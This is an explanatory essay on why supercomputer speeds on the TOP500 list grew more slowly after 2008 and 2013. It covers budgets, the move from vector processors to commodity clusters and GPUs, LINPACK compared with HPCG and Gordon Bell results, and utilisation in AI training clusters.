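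By 2013 the large centres could no longer stretch their purchasing cycles in this way. One reason, according to The Next Platform, is that users also need the additional memory, faster connections and better storage that come with a new machine. It adds that large systems were adopting graphics processors and similar chips in those years, which may have filled part of the gap left by clock speeds, although that too was a gain buyers could make only once.

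Some of the rise in flagship prices may reflect laboratories saving up for longer between purchases. For centres that behaved as Strohmaier describes, growth in the price of the largest machine is therefore an upper estimate of growth in yearly spending.

Big centres bought bigger machines while companies held back, so computing speed became more concentrated at the top of the list. Simon showed this concentration with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. On the November 2026 list, the five exascale systems have about 38% of the combined speed of all 500.

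Electricity gave buyers another reason to stop adding processors. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) says that the slowdown has no definitive cause but lists power among the likely ones. The largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007, for ASC Purple, to 17.8 megawatts in 2017, for the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 (the article prints both in kilowatts). Money spent on electricity is not available for hardware. Even with the budget for more sockets, a centre whose building can't support more power use must put up a new one, wait for more efficient processors or move some of its work to rented machines.

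The race to one exaFLOP/s may also have led some buyers to delay spending until the new technology arrived, as The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* argues. The article treats this as a secondary cause because the list's growth had begun to slow in 2008, long before exascale machines were close.

### Growth at the top and bottom since 2013

The speed of the first-ranked machine rose from 59.7 gigaFLOP/s in 1993 to 33.86 petaFLOP/s in 2013, and then to 2.198 exaFLOP/s in 2026. The first rise took 20 years and the second 13:

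growth to 2013 = (33.86 peta ÷ 59.7 giga)^(1/20) ≈ 1.94 a year

growth since 2013 = (2.198 exa ÷ 33.86 peta)^(1/13) ≈ 1.38 a year

The top speed used to double about once a year, but doubling now takes more than two years. At the earlier rate, the first-ranked machine would have reached about 186 exaFLOP/s in 2026, or 85 times the speed of LineShine.

A growth rate calculated from a few record-holders depends on which ones are used as endpoints. Tianhe-2, the leader in 2013, was nearly twice as fast as Titan, which led the list in November 2012. Starting from Titan instead raises the later growth rate to about 1.43, and ending with El Capitan instead of LineShine lowers it to about 1.35. All of these rates are far below both 1.94 and the 1.89 that Strohmaier and colleagues obtained by fitting a curve through the leaders of every year from 1993 to 2014.

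The last-ranked machine has slowed even more, particularly since 2020:

| Series | Period | Speed at start (FLOP/s) | Speed at end (FLOP/s) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked system | 1993–2013 | 59.7 giga | 33.86 peta | 1.94× |
| First-ranked system | 2013–2026 | 33.86 peta | 2.198 exa | 1.38× |
| Last-ranked system | 1993 to mid-2015 | 0.4 giga | 165 tera | 1.80× |
| Last-ranked system | Mid-2015 to November 2020 | 165 tera | 1.32 peta | 1.47× |
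| Last-ranked system | November 2020 to November 2026 | 1.32 peta | 2.857 peta | 1.14× |
| All 500 combined | November 2020 to November 2026 | 2.43 exa | 19.57 exa | 1.42× |

The 2020 figures are from TOP500 (2020), which already described a flattening growth curve. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) gives the combined speed and the entry level for November 2026.

In 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues expected growth of about 100-fold over the next decade, instead of the historical 1,000-fold, with a further slowdown once Moore's law faltered. In the roughly 11 years since, the speed of the first-ranked system has grown 65-fold and that of the last-ranked system only 17-fold. The Next Platform (2015) was more optimistic. It reported that growth from list to list had been at an all-time low for two years, but expected machines due at national laboratories over the next two or three years to change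 the curve at the top significantly. Those machines arrived, but growth since 2013 has still been only a factor of 1.38 a year.

Writers disagree about how the slower growth compares with Moore's law. Feldman reports that growth in the list's combined speed had fallen below the Moore's law rate by about 2013, while Benhari and colleagues find that growth since then has matched it exactly. They may only be using different definitions of Moore's law. Benhari and colleagues define it as doubling every two years, a factor of 1.41 a year, and the combined speed has grown by a factor of 1.42 a year since 2020.

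Similarly, The Next Platform estimated in November 2025 that the largest machine "should have maybe 8 exaflops" of peak speed on the old trend. This is far less than the 186 exaFLOP/s above because the magazine measured the shortfall from a Moore's law curve, while the larger figure extends the much faster growth of 1993–2013. Growth by a factor of 1.59 a year from Tianhe-2's LINPACK score would have given about 11 exaFLOP/s by the same date, close to the magazine's estimate.

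### Fewer new systems

The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500. The ten fastest machines were the same as in June. The fastest new system was Hangang, a South Korean machine in 12th place with 342.6 petaFLOP/s. Even so, the combined speed of the listed systems rose by 4.4% in six months, and the speed needed to make the list rose by 7.3%.

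The number of new entries had been falling for years. Benhari and colleagues count around 100 a year since 2020, or about 50 per list, down from an earlier average of 190 per list. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) found that nine of the top 25 systems were new, but only about 8% of the other 475. The November 2025 list had 45 new machines.

Owners seem to be keeping their machines longer, although the published ages are hard to reconcile. According to Strohmaier's talk, the average age of a listed system was historically 7.6 months and doubled to more than 15 months between 2008 and 2013. The 2015 paper, however, puts the average age over the earlier period at 1.26 years, which is already 15 months. The two figures for the earlier period may measure different things. If 190 of 500 systems leave every six months, each stays for about 16 months on average, and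 a typical system on any one list is about halfway through its stay, or eight months old. With 50 new systems per list, the average stay would lengthen to five years, and with 27 it would exceed nine. Nine years is implausibly long for a supercomputer, given that Benhari and colleagues put the usual working life at five to seven years, so slower replacement alone is unlikely to explain so few new entries. Either the November 2026 list was an outlier, or more owners are installing machines without submitting them.

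### Machines that never appear on the list

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary, and owners measure their own machines with almost no independent checks, as Benhari and colleagues note. Simon did, however, describe spot checks made through colleagues to confirm that systems existed. Owners also have reasons not to submit results, and The Next Platform names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois among those that do not.

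China's absence has changed the list most. In November 2019, China had 227 systems on the list and the United States had 118, according to CDRinfo. In November 2026, China had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China kept building large computers in between. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that it was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer took part in the ranking.

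The exception is LineShine, a previously unlisted system that entered the list in first place in June 2026 (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026) and stayed there in November, about 21% faster than El Capitan. No Chinese machine had led the list for nine years (Morgan, *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, 2026); the previous one was Sunway TaihuLight in 2017. TOP500 reported no other big Chinese system in November 2026. A single submission can strongly affect the statistics. The combined speed of the list rose by 3.75 exaFLOP/s between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine supplied 2.2 of that. If its owners had kept the result private, the top speed would have seemed not to grow at all in 2026.

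Most large AI clusters are also missing from the TOP500. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running LINPACK as a distraction for the owners of private clusters. A company that sells computing time or trains models gains little by taking its chips out of use to run a benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten from a large American cloud company, yet five such companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that 翁 reports. Epoch AI also estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

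The TOP500's organisers interpret the latest figures as a shift of growth into "AI factories" and a move from capability systems, which can run a single enormous calculation, to capacity systems, which serve many tasks and users at once (Открытые системы, *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500*, 2026). The record low in new entries is therefore poor evidence that the world is buying less computing hardware. It more strongly suggests that the people who buy most of it no longer submit scores.

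Missing machines also hold down the entry level. When an owner does not submit a new machine, an older and slower one stays on the list, and the threshold rises more slowly than it would on a complete list. The entry level has grown by a factor of 1.14 a year since 2020. This is so far below the growth rate of the combined speed that missing machines are probably part of the reason, which makes it a poor measure of what ordinary buyers can get. Strohmaier predicted in 2019 that the end of Moore's law would reduce growth again, this time immediately. The bottom of the list did slow again, but China's withdrawal and the AI boom happened at the same time, so the slowdown does not clearly confirm the prediction.

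The breaks in trend in 2008 and 2013 are much less likely to reflect systems missing from the list. The number of Chinese systems on the list was still rising in 2019, and private AI clusters became important only later, so missing systems of either kind cannot explain why the last-ranked system fell behind its trend in 2008.

### Budgets did not stop rising

Flagship prices rose by about 8% a year in real terms from Roadrunner to El Capitan, faster than the 4.5% a year before the first break, while the machines improved more slowly. The years after 2008 therefore do not show what happens to the largest computers when spending levels off.

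Spending on ordinary systems is less certain. Feldman reports that Hyperion's market analysts expected sales of supercomputing servers to grow by 5.8% a year from 2017, down from the 7.3% they had forecast in 2012. These forecasts cover the whole market and are not adjusted for inflation, but spending keeps rising in both. The difference between them is far too small to explain the fall in the yearly growth factor from 1.91 to 1.55.

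Comparing socket counts with flagship prices suggests that costs explain the slowdown instead. Before 2008, the number of sockets seems to have grown much faster than budgets, so the cost per socket must have fallen. Afterwards, sockets grew by 7% a year and flagship prices by between 4% and 8%, depending on whether the series ends with Summit or El Capitan. If ordinary budgets behaved similarly, the cost per socket had almost stopped falling. Price-performance would then have grown only as fast as speed per socket, by a factor of about 1.45 a year, compared with about 1.8 before 2008. Growth in flagship price-performance also slowed after Roadrunner, though less sharply.

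A clean test of a spending plateau would need level budgets while the technology kept improving. The closest case is Japan's move from the K computer to Fugaku on a nearly unchanged budget. Peak speed still grew by a factor of about 1.54 a year, though this compares only two machines.

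## How commodity clusters replaced vector supercomputers

Before 2008, the cost per socket in a large machine probably fell by about 18% a year, partly because the type of processor changed. In the 1980s the fastest computers ran on vector processors, which Cray and a few other companies designed for scientific work and sold in small numbers. By the mid-2000s most supercomputers ran on chips designed for personal computers and office servers.

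### Why vector processors were expensive

A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers. On the Cray X1, a single instruction can load up to 64 numbers from memory, according to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a review of American supercomputing. With so many requests under way, the processor spends little time waiting for any one of them. But the memory has to deliver the numbers fast enough, and memory that fast was expensive.

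Small production runs raised the price further. If a company spends $100 million designing a processor, it has to recover $100,000 of that cost on each one if it sells 1,000, but only $10 if it sells ten million. Major vector systems numbered only in the hundreds worldwide, while personal computers sold in the millions. Low sales also meant that makers of custom processors could not justify the hand-tuned circuits used in mass-market chips. The National Research Council estimates that custom processors ran at only a quarter of the clock speed of commodity chips made with comparable manufacturing technology.

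None of this was a handicap in the 1970s, when microprocessors were primitive. A unit of sustained computing cost about as much on the Cray-1 as on the Apple II, which the National Research Council treats as the most cost-effective computer of its day. The gap opened later because mass-market chips improved faster. The floating-point speed of commodity microprocessors rose by 59% a year between 1988 and 2004. The price-performance of Cray's flagships had grown by only about 19% a year, based on the prices NCAR paid for its Cray-1A and X-MP.

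### The killer micros

In October 1989 Eugene Brooks, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, started an argument on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Brooks claimed that the best microprocessors, which he called "killer micros", had already overtaken supercomputers on scalar code (programs that handle one number at a time) and would soon overtake them on vector code. He predicted that future supercomputers would contain hundreds or thousands of commodity microprocessors, and that the network joining them would be almost the only custom part.

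Hardly anyone in the discussion disputed the claim about scalar code, but they disagreed about memory. McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, replied that some ocean-science-scale programs ran over 100 times faster on an ETA-10G, a vector supercomputer, than on a workstation chip. A single vector unit needs 24 bytes of memory traffic per clock cycle, since adding two rows of 64-bit numbers means fetching two numbers and storing one at every step. Office software would never use that much bandwidth, so chipmakers had a financial reason not to provide it. Robert Colwell, of the computer maker Multiflow, added that supporting this memory traffic made supercomputers expensive, and that microprocessor companies would have to pay for it too to match their performance.

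Eric Raymond, a programmer, answered that commodity chipmakers could spread development costs over so many sales that they could afford to push silicon further than anyone had expected. George Seibel, a researcher in San Francisco, pointed out that most supercomputer users share the machine with others, so they care more about speed per dollar than about top speed. He said micros would win on that measure.

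Another participant, Hugh LaMaster, said that supercomputers had still been the cheapest source of scalar computing only a couple of years earlier. By 1989 they had lost that advantage, but they were still the cheapest for memory bandwidth and for programs that suited vector processing.

Brooks was a little too optimistic in expecting vector code to fall within a few years. In 1992 the fastest computer was still a vector machine, NEC's SX-3, which reached 90% of its 22 gigaFLOP/s peak on LINPACK (Bell, 1992, *Ultracomputers*). *Supercomputers The Amazing Race* (Bell, 2015) dates the end of the Cray era to 1995 and the T90, which had 32 vector processors and ran at 60 gigaFLOP/s.

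### From Beowulf to System X

NASA wanted a workstation that could sustain one gigaFLOP/s and cost less than $50,000. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker of its Goddard Space Flight Center began building one from PC parts and called it Beowulf. The prototype had 16 Intel DX4 processors joined by ordinary office Ethernet (Merkey, in *Beowulf History*) and cost about $40,000. A later Beowulf with Pentium Pro chips passed one gigaFLOP/s on a simulation of particles attracting each other by gravity, and stayed within NASA's price limit. *Beowulf*, by Ridge, Becker and colleagues, credits the size of the PC market, which was about a hundred times larger than the market for scientific workstations. PC processors had also more than doubled in speed in each of the previous four years.

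Becker shared the 1997 Gordon Bell Prize, whose price-performance category rewards the most useful computing per dollar. HPCwire's *Building an HPC Linux Cluster Has Gotten Simpler, Beowulf Leader Says* (2008) describes the Beowulf project as showing that $50,000 of commodity hardware could equal a $1 million Cray. That twentyfold advantage applied to programs that suited a small cluster. Bader's *Linux and High-Performance Computing* (2026) stresses that Beowulf's designers meant it as a workstation for one scientist, with tens of processors at most. Bader has a stake in this claim because he built a rival Linux cluster with a much faster network in New Mexico in 1998, but the Beowulf team's own papers support it.

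ASCI Red was the first large success for mass-market chips. Intel built it from 9,216 Pentium Pro processors, with a custom network and its own operating systems. At Sandia's price of $55 million and a LINPACK score of 1.34 teraFLOP/s, it cost about $41,000 per gigaFLOP/s, much the same as the Beowulf of a year or so earlier. The comparison is rough because the two performance figures come from different programs. But both machines used the same chip, and they cost about the same per gigaFLOP/s even though ASCI Red's network was expensive and the Beowulf's was very cheap, which suggests that most of the saving came from the chip.

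In 2003 Virginia Tech built a low-cost supercomputer, System X, by connecting 1,100 Apple Power Mac G5 computers, each with two processors, through a commercial InfiniBand network. The cluster took three months to assemble and cost $5.2 million, according to Route Fifty (2004). It entered the TOP500 in third place.

The rest of the list changed more gradually. Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues report in *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing* that 156 systems (31%) on the first TOP500, in June 1993, were highly parallel machines. Most of the others were vector machines. In the top ten that Strohmaier gives for June 2003, only the Earth Simulator used vector processors. By April 2005, clusters made up more than half of the list (*Donald Becker*, Route Fifty, 2005).

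Companies were slower than research laboratories to adopt parallel systems. Dongarra and colleagues explain that until 1995 many companies kept their old vector machines because the new parallel systems were immature, and the vector machines gradually became too slow for the list. Industrial customers returned to the list once manufacturers sold parallel versions of familiar workstations, and their number rose from 85 to 236.

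### Dollars per gigaflop

The Earth Simulator, a Japanese vector machine from 2002, and System X, a Virginia Tech cluster from 2003, are the closest such pair with usable prices. Both appear on the November 2003 list from TOP500 (2003).

| | Earth Simulator | System X |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 5,120 vector | 2,200 PowerPC |
| Price | $375m | $5.2m |
| LINPACK speed (gigaFLOP/s) | 35,860 | 10,280 |
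| LINPACK speed as a share of peak | 88% | 58% |
| Dollars per LINPACK gigaFLOP/s | 10,460 | 506 |

The cluster was about 21 times cheaper per sustained gigaFLOP/s, partly because it came later. Flagship price-performance was growing by a factor of about 1.75 a year, so two machines from the same year would probably have differed by a factor of about 12.

Both prices are debatable. The National Research Council uses $500 million for the Earth Simulator, which would widen the gap. System X's $5.2 million probably omits some costs. Lazou (2000) warned that self-built clusters looked "cheaper on paper" because their owners often didn't count the labour of engineering and commissioning them. But System X would need to have cost about $108 million to match the Earth Simulator's price per gigaFLOP/s, and unpaid labour can't account for that difference.

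System X was unusually cheap even among machines with mass-market processors. Sandia's Red Storm, which combined such processors with a custom network, had almost exactly the Earth Simulator's peak speed and cost $90 million. That was about a quarter of the Earth Simulator's cost, although Red Storm came a few years later. Per unit of peak speed, Red Storm cost over seven times as much as System X. For a national laboratory that wanted a well-connected machine with a manufacturer's support, the saving from commodity chips was probably well below twelvefold.

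### The Earth Simulator's memory

The Earth Simulator led five consecutive TOP500 lists, starting in June 2002. In November 2003 it was still 2.6 times as fast as the second-placed machine, ASCI Q at Los Alamos, even though much of the money spent on it went to memory bandwidth, which LINPACK hardly tests.

The National Research Council compares processors by how many 64-bit words they can fetch from memory for each operation they can perform. The NEC SX-6, the Earth Simulator's processor, could fetch 0.5 words and the Cray X1 0.33, but a 3.4-gigahertz Intel Xeon only 0.11. For a program that adds two long rows of numbers, each operation moves three words. The best possible speeds are therefore

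SX-6: 0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 17% of peak, or 1.3 gigaFLOP/s

Xeon: 0.11 ÷ 3 ≈ 4% of peak, or about 0.25 gigaFLOP/s

The two processors have similar peaks (8 and 6.8 gigaFLOP/s), yet the vector processor is about five times as fast on this task. Commodity chips do even worse when a program needs numbers scattered around memory. They fetch data in blocks of up to 16 words, and a program that uses only one word from a 16-word block wastes fifteen-sixteenths of the bandwidth. Programs that reuse data many times avoid the problem, because the data stay in the small, fast cache on the chip. For those programs, commodity clusters were the most cost-effective machines available.

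System X was 31 times cheaper than the Earth Simulator per unit of peak speed, but only about seven times cheaper per unit of memory bandwidth if its processors had the Xeon's ratio of bandwidth to speed. Its paired processors probably had around half that ratio, which would make it about four times cheaper. McCalpin's 1989 objection was therefore largely right that commodity chips would lack memory bandwidth, but vector machines had become more expensive even per unit of bandwidth, their main strength.

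### Costs that moved into networks and programming

A cluster also has to pass data between its computers, and a cheap network is slow at this. The National Research Council reports that a processor in an ordinary cluster might wait 10,000 clock cycles for data from another part of the machine, compared with about 600 on a well-designed custom machine. Programmers could reduce these delays by combining small messages into large ones, but this made their programs more complicated.

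Larger clusters made the communication problem worse. A weather model, for example, might divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and give each of p processors a cube of it. The calculation per processor falls as 1/p, but the surface of the cube, across which neighbours exchange data, falls only as 1/p^(2/3). Communication therefore grows relative to calculation as p^(1/3), so a cluster with eight times as many processors has to communicate twice as much for each operation. Any part of the program that cannot run in parallel also limits its speed. If that part takes 1% of the running time on one processor, no number of processors can make the program more than 100 times faster.

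Clusters were also less reliable. Manufacturers designed commodity processors to run for a few years between failures, which is fine for an office computer, but a machine with thousands of them had a failure every few hours. Programs running long calculations therefore had to save their progress repeatedly.

Ridge and colleagues admitted that programming a cluster was much harder than writing sequential code, but they thought scientists would tolerate it because many had already learned the techniques on earlier parallel machines. The price per gigaFLOP/s does not include this programming effort, so the switch to clusters raised measured price-performance by more than it lowered the cost of a finished calculation, especially for users who had to rewrite old programs.

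### A higher level or a faster rate

A change of technology can raise the level of price-performance, its growth rate, or both. If the new parts are k times as cost-effective as the old ones and then improve by a factor of b a year, total growth over T years is

total growth = k × b^T

average yearly growth = b × k^(1/T)

If switching to commodity clusters gives a one-time tenfold gain in price-performance during a decade when parts improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, price-performance grows 577-fold over that decade, an average factor of 1.89 a year. Over the next decade it would grow only 58-fold, because buyers who have already switched would gain only from better parts. A forecaster who extended the earlier average would instead predict another 577-fold increase.

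Flagship prices roughly indicate k for the move to microprocessors. Price-performance rose about 1,040-fold between the Cray X-MP of 1986 and ASCI Red in 1997. If microprocessors had improved by 59% a year at a constant price, they would account for a factor of about 160, leaving a one-time gain of about sixfold. That is reasonably close to the fourfold difference between the Earth Simulator and Red Storm.

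The gain was not yet available in 1986, since LaMaster still found vector machines cheaper for suitable work in 1989. Some of it came in the early 1990s, when PC chips were doubling in speed every year and catching up with more expensive chips. That catch-up was also temporary, so it is part of the one-time gain.

But the switch also put supercomputers on a faster-improving technology. If Cray's earlier growth of 19% a year had continued for those 11 years, price-performance would have risen only about sevenfold. After ASCI Red, when the largest machines had already changed processors, price-performance kept growing by a factor of 1.75 a year until Roadrunner. As Raymond had argued, the lasting benefit of mass-market chips was that their buyers kept funding the next generation. Over a decade or more, this mattered much more than the sixfold jump.

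Everyone could buy inexpensive clusters, so having one soon stopped being enough for a high rank. Reed, Gannon and Dongarra observe in *HPC Forecast* that a few million dollars once bought a vector machine or a cluster in the top ten, but a machine near the top now costs hundreds of millions.

### Accelerators as a second gain

Graphics processors (GPUs) entered supercomputers as accelerators, extra chips that take over most of the arithmetic from the main processors. China's Tianhe-1A led the TOP500 with them in 2010, followed by Titan at Oak Ridge in 2012 and Summit in 2018. A GPU applies the same operation to many numbers at once, much as a vector processor does. Its first market was video games, which also funded fast memory. In 2005 the National Research Council noted that memory chips made for graphics had several times the bandwidth of ordinary ones, though McCalpin had doubted that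 there would be a mass market for such memory.

Oak Ridge's machines show what happened when one laboratory made the change:

| Machine | Year | Accelerators | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) | Yearly growth since the previous machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 2008 | None | 1.64 | |
| Titan | 2012 | GPUs | 27 | 2.01× |
| Summit | 2018 | GPUs | 207 | 1.40× |
| Frontier | 2022 | GPUs | 2,060 | 1.78× |

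Speed doubled every year while the laboratory was adding GPUs, then grew much more slowly between Titan and Summit, which both had them. Growth picked up with Frontier, but Frontier cost about 2.5 times as much as Summit in real terms, and speed per dollar again grew by a factor of about 1.41 a year. These rates are consistent with a one-time gain from adding GPUs.

The contribution of GPUs is harder to determine, because the series has no price for Titan. Jaguar and Summit cost about the same after inflation, and price-performance rose about 142-fold between them. Before 2014, speed per socket in systems without accelerators grew by a factor of 1.45 a year. If that growth had continued until 2018 at a constant cost per socket, it would have raised price-performance 41-fold between the two machines. The remaining factor of about 3.5 is a plausible estimate of what GPUs added. It would be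 larger if ordinary processors improved more slowly after 2014, and smaller if part of Summit's low price came from its early contract.

Japan's flagships, K and Fugaku, suggest a smaller gain from GPUs. Neither used accelerators, yet the Japanese price per teraFLOP/s fell slightly relative to the American price, from 3.9 to 3.3 times as much. If GPUs were a large advantage, that ratio should have risen. The comparison is imperfect because Fugaku's main processors have vector instructions, which gave it some of the same benefit without a separate chip.

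Accelerators kept the fastest machines on their old growth path only briefly. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Khan, Sim and colleagues, 2021) compares each leading system with a projection that starts from the 1993 leader and doubles every 18 months. It puts Tianhe-2, which also had accelerators, almost 100 times above the projection in 2013, and Summit only 18 times above it. The Tianhe-2 figure looks too high, since the LINPACK scores give a factor of about 55, but even from 55 the lead shrank by two-thirds while accelerators were spreading through the list.

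Accelerators already accounted for 92% of Summit's processor cores, so a successor also could not gain much by moving more work to them. AI developers have since found a similar gain in lower-precision arithmetic, which is limited too because numbers can be shortened only so far.

If the move to microprocessors raised price-performance sixfold and accelerators raised it another 3.5-fold, the two together raised it about 21-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is around 15% of the 1.3-billion-fold growth in price-performance between the Cray-1A and El Capitan. Even if the move to microprocessors accounted for the full 21-fold gap between the Earth Simulator and System X, the combined share of microprocessors and accelerators would be only about 20%.

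## LINPACK scores compared with performance on real applications

A dollar bought about 1.3 billion times as much peak speed in 2024 as in 1977, but most programs run far below the peak. LINPACK comes closer to it than most. On HPCG, a benchmark that resembles many scientific simulations, the same machines are often about a hundred times slower than on LINPACK. Xinhua reports that LineShine scored 22 petaFLOP/s on HPCG in the November 2026 rankings, 1.0% of its LINPACK score. If the gap between the two benchmarks widened over the decades, useful speed grew less than the published LINPACK scores did, and spending accounted for a larger share of the growth.

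### Arithmetic per number fetched

The gap comes from how often a program reuses each number it takes from memory. LINPACK spreads its ⅔n³ operations over a matrix of n² coefficients, so each coefficient takes part in roughly ⅔n of them. The matrix is far too big for a processor's cache, so the program works through it in square blocks. Multiplying two blocks of b × b numbers takes 2b³ operations but involves only 3b² numbers, including the result:

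operations per number = 2b³ ÷ 3b² = ⅔b

According to Strohmaier and colleagues, LINPACK mainly tests how fast each core does arithmetic and, to a lesser extent, the network. When LINPACK uses blocks of 300 × 300, the processor performs 200 operations for every number it moves, which leaves plenty of time to fetch the next block.

HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradients) solves the kind of equations that arise when a simulation divides space into a grid. Each point interacts only with itself and its 26 neighbours, so an equation has at most 27 non-zero coefficients, however large the grid. The program passes through all the coefficients again and again, improving an approximate answer each time. In one pass over the matrix, a coefficient takes part in one multiplication and one addition. It occupies 8 bytes, plus typically another 4 to record its position, and by the next pass it has usually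 left the cache. The processor therefore performs about two operations for every 12 bytes it reads, which sets a rough ceiling:

highest HPCG speed ≈ memory bandwidth in bytes per second ÷ 6

Extra arithmetic units do nothing to raise that ceiling.

| System | LINPACK (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 0.96% |
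| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.55% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |
| CHIE-4 | 135 | 3.76 | 2.8% |

The scores come from the June table in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) gives the same figures for LineShine and El Capitan in November.

El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but only 9% faster on HPCG, mostly because of memory bandwidth. Each Fugaku processor has about 1,024 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for a peak of 3.4 teraFLOP/s, or 0.30 bytes per operation. Each AMD chip in El Capitan has 5,300 gigabytes per second for about 63 teraFLOP/s, or 0.085 bytes per operation. El Capitan as a whole has more than five times Fugaku's peak speed but less than 1.5 times its bandwidth. At six bytes per operation, bandwidth limits HPCG to about 27 petaFLOP/s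 on Fugaku and 40 on El Capitan. Fugaku reached 59% of its limit and El Capitan 44%, so something besides bandwidth, perhaps the network or better-tuned software, also helped Fugaku.

CHIE-4, a SoftBank cluster of Nvidia B200 chips, ranks 21st on LINPACK and eighth on HPCG. Nvidia designed the B200 for AI, with very fast memory and comparatively little 64-bit arithmetic. A high ratio of HPCG to LINPACK performance can therefore reflect unusually good memory or just a small number of 64-bit arithmetic units. El Capitan's low ratio isn't necessarily a fault, because removing arithmetic units wouldn't make it faster on HPCG and would slow down programs that use them.

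HPCG ranked 129 systems in November 2025, just over a quarter of the TOP500, and their order differed significantly from their LINPACK order, according to the benchmark's own site (HPCG, 2025). JUPITER Booster, the fifth-fastest machine on LINPACK, has no HPCG score.

### Gordon Bell Prize winners

Real applications can do far better than HPCG. Besides its price-performance award, the Gordon Bell Prize has a category for sustained performance on a scientific application. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the winners in that category from 1993 to 2014 with the top LINPACK score each November. They averaged 50% of that score, or 45% without four outliers. A simulation of 322 million particles on ASCI Red reached 32% in 1997, and a simulation of the global atmosphere on the Earth Simulator reached 74% in 2002.

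The two series also grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 1.85 a year for the prize winners and 1.89 for LINPACK. The researchers report a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, but this is weak evidence, since almost any two series that both grow several hundred thousandfold will correlate strongly. The growth rates are more informative. If an application runs at a fraction f of the LINPACK score, then

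growth in application speed = (later f ÷ earlier f) × growth in LINPACK score

When f stays at one half, the two fractions cancel, and LINPACK gives the right growth rate even though it overstates every machine's speed by a factor of two. Between 1993 and 2014, f seems to have fallen slightly. The fitted rates imply that it fell by about a third, with application speed growing about 410,000-fold and LINPACK speed 640,000-fold. The yearly ratios also fell, averaging 52% in the first ten years and 42% in the last ten, excluding outliers.

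A decline of that size hardly changes how much of the long-run growth is due to spending rather than price-performance. Even if the useful fraction of peak speed had fallen a hundredfold between the Cray-1A and El Capitan, useful speed would still have grown 180-million-fold, and spending's share of the growth would have risen only from 11% to about 13.5%.

Prize winners are a favourable sample, however. The teams spend 6–12 months preparing an entry, often with most of a leading machine to themselves, and the committee looks for high performance. The comparison also involves some selection. The 2014 winner ran on Anton 2, a special-purpose machine for simulating molecules, and reported no FLOP/s figure, so the comparison uses the finalist with the highest reported figure instead. Two earlier entries ran on GRAPE-6, a machine built specifically to calculate gravity, and one of them beat the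 top LINPACK score by 60%. An ordinary research group with an old program and a small share of a machine would probably do much worse, perhaps closer to HPCG scores.

More recent winners have stayed at about half the top score. In 2023 a team led by Vikram Gavini of the University of Michigan simulated metallic alloys on Frontier at a sustained 660 petaFLOP/s, 55% of the highest LINPACK score that November. A year later Giuseppe Barca's team simulated large biological molecules on the same machine at 1,007 petaFLOP/s, 58% of the score that had just put El Capitan in first place. Both teams worked on quantum-mechanical problems that they could organise largely as dense matrix arithmetic, much like LINPACK.

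Growth in application speed slowed too, which helps to rule out one explanation of the slowdown in LINPACK growth, that the benchmark no longer reflected what machines could do. From 2013 to 2023 the speed of the prize entries grew by a factor of 1.51 a year and the top LINPACK score by 1.43. From 2014 to 2024 the factors were 1.45 and 1.48.

Hardware growth rates measured in FLOP/s leave out improvements in method. The 2025 Gordon Bell Prize went to Stefan Henneking, Omar Ghattas and colleagues for a tsunami warning system that infers the movement of the seafloor from pressure sensors. They estimated that a conventional solution would take 50 years on 512 GPUs. By doing most of the computation in advance, partly on El Capitan, they cut the calculation needed during an earthquake to 0.2 seconds, a roughly ten-billion-fold speedup.

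### How much of its peak an AI cluster uses

Training an AI model resembles LINPACK more than HPCG, but it uses lower-precision numbers, which changes how the machines rank. On HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version of LINPACK, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.2 times its LINPACK score, according to IT-Online. That is more than twice LineShine's score, although LineShine is faster in 64-bit arithmetic. CHIE-4 has the largest gain, scoring 24.4 times its LINPACK result.

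AI developers usually report utilisation as model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = (operations the model needs per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of one petaFLOP/s. Each token takes 600 billion operations, so at 40% MFU the cluster processes about 6.7 million tokens a second. MFU counts only the operations that the model requires, so it falls when chips repeat calculations to avoid storing the results.

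Google's engineers introduced model FLOPs utilization in 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that they trained at 46.2%. Later values have not been consistently higher. In 2025 Huawei reported 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE, which it trained on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. In a mixture-of-experts model like this one, each token passes through only some of the parameters, which reduces the number of operations but increases the data moved between chips per operation.

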